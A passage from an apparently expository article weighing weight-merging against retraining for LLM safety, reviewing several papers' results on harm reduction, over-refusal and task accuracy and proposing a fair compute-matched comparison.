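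The retrained model doesn't dominate SLERP or DARE-TIES, whose win rates are 3.0 and 3.5 points higher. If those leads are real, merging adds two models to the frontier. The win rates come from 200 prompts, each translated into the six languages. The margin of error on a 75% win rate would be about 2.5 points if all 1,200 comparisons were independent, and 6 points if the translations added no information.

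Strangely, safety data alone improved general answers more than general data did. With supervised fine-tuning, the usual trade-off appeared: the safety-only model was the safest, with 64.4% fewer harmful outputs, but had the lowest win rate, 64.8%, so it did not dominate any merge. Neither training method was tested on a mix with between 15% and 100% safety data, where a good compromise might be.

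Several other differences favoured the merges. The researchers tried five weight values for each merging method but only one ratio for the baseline. The merges may also have drawn on more safety data. If the two parents trained on equal amounts of data, half the examples behind a merge concerned safety.

In English, the 15% mix reduced harm by 68.8%, more than any of the four DPO merges, which ranged from 33.4% to 59.7%. SLERP's lead in the average over languages came mostly from Hindi and French. A developer with mainly English-speaking users would have reason to prefer the mix for safety, or the safety-only model, which reduced harm in English by 76.4%.

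The linear merges are 6 to 7.5 points less safe than the mix after both kinds of training, although in the separate weight sweep a safety share of 0.3 was enough to beat it. The paper does not report which weights produced the main results, so the search for weights may have favoured general quality.

Another experiment in the same paper tests merging more fairly, because the merged model and the baseline use the same share of safety data. Aakanksha and colleagues trained one model for each of six languages, always with 15% safety data, and merged all six with TIES. The baseline was a single model trained on all six languages at the same ratio. The merge reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more and raised general performance by up to 3.8 points. But merging only the English, French and Spanish models did better than merging all six, by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general performance, so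 adding models to a merge can worsen both.

The researchers also combined the two approaches. Merging first and then running DPO reduced harm by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% for the reverse order, but lowered the win rate from 78.0% to 74.0%. The model trained only on safety data beat the merge-first version on both scores.

### Safety training that somebody else paid for

Developers of specialist models can often download a well-aligned general model with the same pre-trained base. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) takes advantage of this with a method called MergeAlign. It adds two task vectors at full strength to pre-trained Llama-3-8B:

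$$\theta=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\tau_{\text{domain}}+\tau_{\text{aligned}}$$

The domain vector comes from a medical or financial expert model, and the aligned vector comes from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The retraining baselines start from the expert model and train on 7,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, using either DPO or a related method, ORPO. Most of these baselines use LoRA. All scores for the medical model are percentages, and higher is better.

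| Model | Medical tasks | Safe answers, BeaverTails | Safe answers, HH red-team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expert | 61.4 | 67.8 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Expert with DPO | 59.5 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Expert with ORPO | 59.8 | 81.5 | 45.8 |
| Expert with ORPO, all weights trained | 58.6 | 89.6 | not reported |
| Expert with ORPO, Safe-RLHF data | 60.3 | 86.1 | not reported |
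| SLERP merge | 62.2 | 95.5 | 92.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 |

MergeAlign keeps the expert model's medical score and gains nearly all of the general model's safety, and the merge takes three or four minutes on one GPU. This is a strong result for a developer who already has both parent models. The results for the financial model are similar.

The result is weak evidence about merging as an alternative to training, because the merged model inherits all of Meta's alignment work while the baseline is trained on 7,000 examples. Improving the baseline, ORPO, narrowed its gap to MergeAlign on BeaverTails. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA closed 44% of the gap, and switching to Safe-RLHF, whose responses to unsafe prompts are more informative, closed 26%. The paper doesn't combine the two changes, but the better one still left a ten-point gap, so a somewhat larger effort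 might not have closed it.

A better baseline for the developer's case would be Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on the medical data, perhaps with some safety examples mixed in. Like the merged model, it would inherit Meta's alignment. The comparison should also include harmless requests, because both models could inherit needless refusals from Llama-3-8B-Instruct along with its safety.

MergeAlign doesn't work for every kind of expert model. With Qwen2.5 models, it made a coding model safer with little loss of ability, but merging a mathematics model with the general one lowered both safety and mathematical ability. The paper suggests that reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. The full-strength addition may also have contributed, because its coefficients sum to 2, a scale at which one of Jeong's Llama blends had already lost its ability to write code. Randomly dropping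 half of the weight changes with DARE helped somewhat, but not enough to make the mathematics merge useful.

### Five specialists or one mixture

Yang and colleagues' study of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness matches the resources of merged and retrained models more closely. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups and trained one specialist model on each group for a single pass. They then merged the specialists and compared the results with baselines, each a single model trained on a mixture of datasets. Together, the five specialists process about as much data as one model trained once on everything.

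The paper compared three ways of mixing training data with thirteen merging methods. The simplest mixing approach set the ratio of honesty and harmlessness data to helpfulness data at 1/5, 1/10 or 1/20. Another used a reward model to select examples. Hummer, the best of the three, left out datasets whose goals conflicted too strongly. The merging methods included the paper's own, RESM, which breaks each layer's task vectors into their main directions and weights each specialist model by how much of its change comes from unusually large updates.

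These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with higher scores better throughout:

| Model | Safety (SaladBench) | Harmless requests answered (OR-Bench) | Honesty | Helpfulness | Published gain, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.2 | 27.0 | 53.5 | 58.8 | – |
| Hummer mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 | 55.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Rewarded-soup merge | 90.9 | 50.1 | 57.6 | 59.9 | 9.6 |
| RESM merge | 89.9 | 69.3 | 58.2 | 59.6 | 15.0 |
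| Trained in sequence, two stages | 90.6 | 78.0 | 52.2 | 58.1 | 13.0 |

The published gain averages the relative changes in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where harmlessness is the average of SaladBench and OR-Bench. Of RESM's 15.0 points, 11.6 come from harmlessness. Its SaladBench score fell, so that improvement comes entirely from fewer over-refusals. The starting model answered only 27% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, so almost any method that made it less cautious would have produced a large gain.

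Neither RESM nor Hummer is better on every axis. RESM answers many more harmless requests and is more honest, while Hummer is safer and slightly more helpful. The safety difference is 2.2 points, which means that RESM gives about 28% more unsafe answers. Hummer could be the better choice for a developer with a strict limit on harmful compliance.

The last row of the table comes from another experiment in the same paper. Yang and colleagues trained one model in stages, first on data about helpfulness and honesty and then on data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Although it used only two of the five groups of data, that model beats RESM by 0.6 points on safety (SaladBench) and 8.7 points on over-refusal (OR-Bench). The safety difference could be noise, but the over-refusal difference is too large for that. RESM is still 6 points more honest and 1.5 points more helpful. The retrained model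 would therefore be ahead on a plot of harmful compliance against over-refusal, but both models would be on the frontier if the plot included honesty.

On Mistral-7B the order changes, and RESM beats the two-stage model on both refusal tests, scoring 84.3 against 82.8 on SaladBench and 80.3 against 78.5 on OR-Bench. It also beats Hummer on every measure except honesty, where it trails by about half a point. The Mistral results are the better evidence for RESM, even though the published gain is only 3.4%.

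These results are weaker evidence for merging in general. On each base model, only four of the thirteen merges had a higher published gain than Hummer, and only RESM and a closely related method, TSVM, did so on both. A developer who picked a merging method at random would probably have done worse than the best mixture.

Hummer's published harmlessness average on Llama is 73.2, but its two components average 71.1. Correcting the average lowers Hummer's gain from 10.2% to 9.0%, and seven of the thirteen merges then beat it. Some of those leads are less than a point, so the count is weak evidence either way.

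A merge could also beat a mixture simply because the specialists it was built from were tuned more. The researchers searched four values of a DPO setting and two learning rates for the specialists, which allows up to eight runs per specialist. They describe three ratios for the simplest mixture and a single conflict threshold for Hummer.

### Training together, in sequence or apart

Order matters as much as ratio when a model has to learn something quite different from refusal. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to understand images. Although they filtered unsafe examples out of the training data, the average attack success rate (ASR) on text requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%.

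They then tried adding image-based safety data in two ways, either mixed into the image training or in a separate stage afterwards:

| Training | ASR, text | ASR, images | XSTest questions refused | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 64.3 |
| Images and safety together | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 64.1 |
| Images, then safety | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 42.3 |

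Training on both together fixed the responses to harmful images but did little for text. Training in sequence fixed the responses to both text and images but made over-refusal and accuracy much worse. The merge combined 40% of the sequentially trained model with 60% of a model that had received extra training on conversations about images. Its accuracy was 61.7%, and its attack success rate, averaged over text and images, was 0.5%, compared with 24% for the model trained on both together.

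On those two axes, the merged model is a much better compromise than either retrained model. It dominates the sequentially trained model, and although it is 2.4 points less accurate than the jointly trained one, it gives far fewer harmful answers.

The sequential model's accuracy fell by only 5.2 and 2.8 points on two of the three image benchmarks, but on the third, MME, it fell from 61.2 to 2.0. The tests require an exact match with the right option, and 2.0 is far below what guessing would earn, so the model was probably refusing or answering in the wrong format. The merge may have done more to fix this problem than to restore the model's understanding of images. Including a few ordinary image examples in the safety stage might have fixed it too.

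The merged model also drew on more data, since one of its parents trained on about 46,000 extra image conversations that the joint model never saw. Lee and colleagues chose the 40% share by averaging safety and accuracy on the benchmarks they report, but they describe only one mixture for joint training. The joint model failed mainly on text, so training it on a larger share of text-based safety examples is an obvious thing to try.

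The comparison that puts merging ahead also leaves out XSTest. This omission is serious because the merge's safe parent refuses 73.2% of harmless questions. A blend with 40% of that parent might refuse far fewer or nearly as many, and its place on the frontier depends on that refusal rate.

### A separate model for every balance

Sometimes the goal is a whole range of models, because different users want different balances. With two rewards, R₁ for helpfulness and R₂ for harmlessness, direct retraining maximises

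$$(1-\mu)\,R_1+\mu\,R_2$$

for each preference weight μ. Ten balances take ten training runs. The rewarded-soup method trains one model for each reward and averages their weights in whatever proportions a user prefers, so ten balances take two runs. If the averaged models are nearly as good as the retrained ones, this saves 80% of the training.

Yang and colleagues include a rewarded soup in their comparison, but at only one balance per base model. On Llama, the soup's published gain is 9.6%, close to the Hummer mixture's 10.2%. On Mistral, the soup is slightly worse than the untouched model, at −0.2%, while Hummer gains 1.5%. These results don't test the method's main claimed advantage, because that would require several soups at different balances and a retrained model for each.

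*Correctness vs Efficiency* found that interpolation was a good substitute for repeated training on code generation, but *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* found it less reliable for helpfulness and harmlessness. A company that wants to offer many settings may accept some loss of quality, but a developer who will deploy one model has less reason to, because a single extra training run at the chosen balance may do better.

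The outcome also depends on the data mixture. Two of the DPO merges by Aakanksha and colleagues dominate the model trained on 15% safety data, but none dominates the model trained on 100%. The rest of the mixture matters too, as the harmless examples in Sun's safety training showed. A claim that merging beats retraining is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of safety data, what else was in the mixture and how many alternatives the researchers tried.

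### A fair contest on a fixed budget

A fair comparison starts merging and retraining from the same model and gives them the same data. If one endpoint of the merge is a released chat model, retraining should be allowed to start from it too. Both methods should also get equal compute, including the compute used to train the endpoints, and a similar amount of tuning.

In a hypothetical case, a team has 12,000 medical examples and 3,000 safety examples. Training each model takes two passes over its data, at one GPU-hour per 1,000 examples per pass, so the medical endpoint takes 24 GPU-hours and the safety endpoint takes 6. Scoring one model on harmful, harmless and medical prompts takes two GPU-hours, so scoring both endpoints and nine blends takes another 22, for a total of 52.

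A single run on all 15,000 examples also takes 30 hours. If the team saves eleven checkpoints during the run, scoring them all takes 22 hours and gives retraining as many chances to produce a good result as merging has. Scoring only the final model would give retraining one chance and merging eleven.

| Plan | Training hours | Models scored | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two endpoints and nine blends | 30 | 11 | 52 |
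| One mixture, with eleven checkpoints | 30 | 11 | 52 |
| Three pairs of endpoints, with nine blends each | 90 | 33 | 156 |
| Five mixtures with different safety shares | 150 | 5 | 160 |

The checkpoints differ in length of training, but all use the full dataset's safety share of 20%. To test shares of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the team needs five runs. Each should process a total of 30,000 examples, which means repeating some safety examples or leaving some out. At 60%, each safety example appears six times in training, which creates a risk of overfitting that the merge doesn't have.

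The larger budget could change which method wins. Suppose the best blend has an ASR of 4% and a medical score of 67, while the best checkpoint from the 20% mixture has an ASR of 9% and a score of 66. Merging then wins on both measures at 52 hours. If the best checkpoint from the 40% mixture has an ASR of 3% and a score of 67.5, retraining wins at 160 hours, unless merging the two extra pairs of endpoints produces a better blend. Reporting results at both budgets is therefore more useful than declaring a single winner.

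Merging has more chances of a lucky score because the comparison includes 27 blends but only five mixtures. For both methods, evaluators should therefore choose models on one set of prompts and report scores from another, with the same judge, decoding settings and limits. Where the frontiers cross, their hypervolumes can summarise them, but only if both use the same reference point and include every axis. Training each plan again with a new random seed would show whether the difference between the methods is larger than the variation between runs.

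A developer who already has both endpoints doesn't need to count the time spent training them. Scoring the endpoints and nine blends still takes 22 hours. The alternative is further safety training of the medical model, which takes 6 hours per attempt and 2 to score. After scoring the two endpoints, the developer has time for two attempts within the same 22 hours, perhaps with different learning rates or with some medical examples mixed in to limit forgetting. If neither attempt matches the best blend, the developer has a good practical reason to merge, regardless of the result of a comparison that counts the endpoints' training.
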